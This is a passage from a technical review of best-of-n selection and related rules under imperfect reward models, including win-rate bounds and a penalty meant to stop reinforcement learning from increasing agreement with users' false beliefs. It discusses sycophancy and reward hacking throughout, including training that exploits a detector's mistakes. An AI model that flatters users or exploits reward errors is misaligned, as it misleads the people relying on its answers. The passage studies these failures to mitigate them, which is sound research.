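Sriraman and Block mainly aim to defend ordinary best-of-n. Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that it is not optimal when success is measured by average true reward and the reward model's error by its average squared difference from that reward. Sriraman and Block reply that both measures are poorly suited to how best-of-n is used in practice. People supply comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical true reward. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n picks.

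They measure success by win rate instead, meaning the chance that the selected answer beats a random answer from the starting model according to the true ranking. The reward model's error ε is, apart from ties, the share of random pairs that it puts in the wrong order. They then compare best-of-n with any target model π* that one might wish to match. Up to constant factors, best-of-n's win rate falls short of the target's by at most

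$$n\,\varepsilon\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{n/\log(1/\varepsilon)}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the probability that π* puts on answers beyond M times what the starting model gives them. The left-hand term is the cost of exploiting errors. Since best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, pairs that the reward model gets wrong can matter at most about n times as much. The right-hand term is the cost of drawing too few answers to find the good ones. They also prove that for any rule that only draws answers and scores them, there are cases in which it can't do better than this, apart from a logarithmic factor. With n well chosen, best-of-n is therefore about as good as such a rule can be in the worst case.

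The proof soundly supports best-of-n under its assumptions, but the developer has to tune n, and Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n can still exploit the reward model's errors when n is too large. The proof also shows optimality only in the worst case, so a rule designed using knowledge of a particular reward model's errors may do better.

The third concerns what the "true ranking" ranks. If it ranks answers by people's considered preferences, a false answer that people prefer counts as a win, and the theorem's guarantee is about approval. If it ranks true answers above false ones and treats all true answers as equal, ε is large almost by definition, because a reward model with continuous scores never produces a tie and so counts as half wrong on every pair of answers that are both true or both false. In the running example, such pairs contribute 0.25 to ε, and the mixed pairs that the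 score gets wrong contribute another 0.19. The error term is then about 0.36n, which by the third draw exceeds 1, the most a win rate can fall short by. Even a reward model that always put true answers above false ones would have ε = 0.25. The bound therefore guarantees little about truth unless the scores are also pass or fail.

Win rate also doesn't measure how bad a loss is. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ε does not limit the loss in average true reward, because a disastrous answer counts the same as a slightly worse one. That may be fine for questions of style, but for medical questions a developer would probably want the harm bound as well.

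### Subtracting a penalty for false agreement

All the rules so far leave the scores alone. Shapira and colleagues change them, in a way designed to stop reinforcement learning from making a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model did, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would give. The answer is ordinary training with a fixed amount taken off the score of every agreeing answer:

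$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1(\beta)}{m_0(\beta)}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. These averages already decide whether training increases agreement, and the correction is just large enough to cancel the difference.

Suppose every false answer in the running example is an agreeing one. At β = 1.14, training raises the share of true answers, so λ* is zero. At β = 4, training would cut the share from 50% to 18%. The log ratio is 1.52, so λ* = 0.38, and subtracting 0.38 points from every false answer's score brings the share back to 50%. The share goes no higher because λ* is the smallest correction that prevents deterioration, so if the starting model is right one time in ten, the corrected model is also right one time in ten.

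Finding a separate λ for every question would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps the average from getting worse, though individual questions still can. Take two questions at β = 4 whose false answers have spreads of 1.1 and 1.2. Without a penalty, true answers make up 58% and 18%, an average of 38%. A common penalty of 0.15 restores the average to 50%, but the share is 72% on the first question and 28% on the second.

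The penalty requires judging whether the user's belief is false and whether an answer agrees with it, neither of which the score measures. For the second judgement, the paper suggests using another language model as a judge, training a small classifier, or reading a signal from the model's internal activations. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that subtracting such an internal signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their own correction, and they say it remains open whether a minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

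They also warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses a random tenth of false answers and the penalty is large enough that training eliminates the rest. At β = 4, true answers would make up about 69% of the total, compared with 18% without the detector. At β = 6, they would make up about 7%, because the missed false answers still have the larger spread, so even a good detector only delays the reversal.

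### Which rules need to know what is true

Moya and colleagues' argument about automatic checkers also applies here. A rule that uses only texts and scores works the same way whichever answers are true. In the running example, stopping at 32 draws returns an answer from the higher-scoring group 57% of the time, which helps if that group is true and hurts if it is false. A rule that uses no labels must therefore rely on an assumption about how texts or scores relate to truth, and different rules rely on different assumptions.

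| Rule | What it must be told about truth | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Nothing | The higher-scoring group is the true one |
| Adapting to the tail | Nothing | High scores are reliable when the tail is light |
| Voting among winners | Nothing | The true answer wins more often than any other |
| Sampling from the top fraction | Nothing to run it, but labels help to choose the fraction | The starting model rarely gives the answers one wants to avoid |
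| Tuned best-of-n and its soft versions | Labels on a sample of questions | New questions resemble the sample |
| Penalty for false agreement | Whether the user's belief is false and whether each answer agrees | The detector still works after training against it |

Debate with an opponent, which helped judges in Khan's experiments, gets its information about truth from the opponent's rebuttals.

Testing moderate selection with labels takes far fewer draws than testing extreme selection. In the running example, a developer who knows that the base rate is 50% could draw 2,000 answers, label the top 200, and have about an 80% chance of confirming that the top tenth is better than average. Confirming that the top 0.1% is worse than average would take only about 240 labels, but the developer would have to draw 240,000 answers to that one question to get that many in the top 0.1%.
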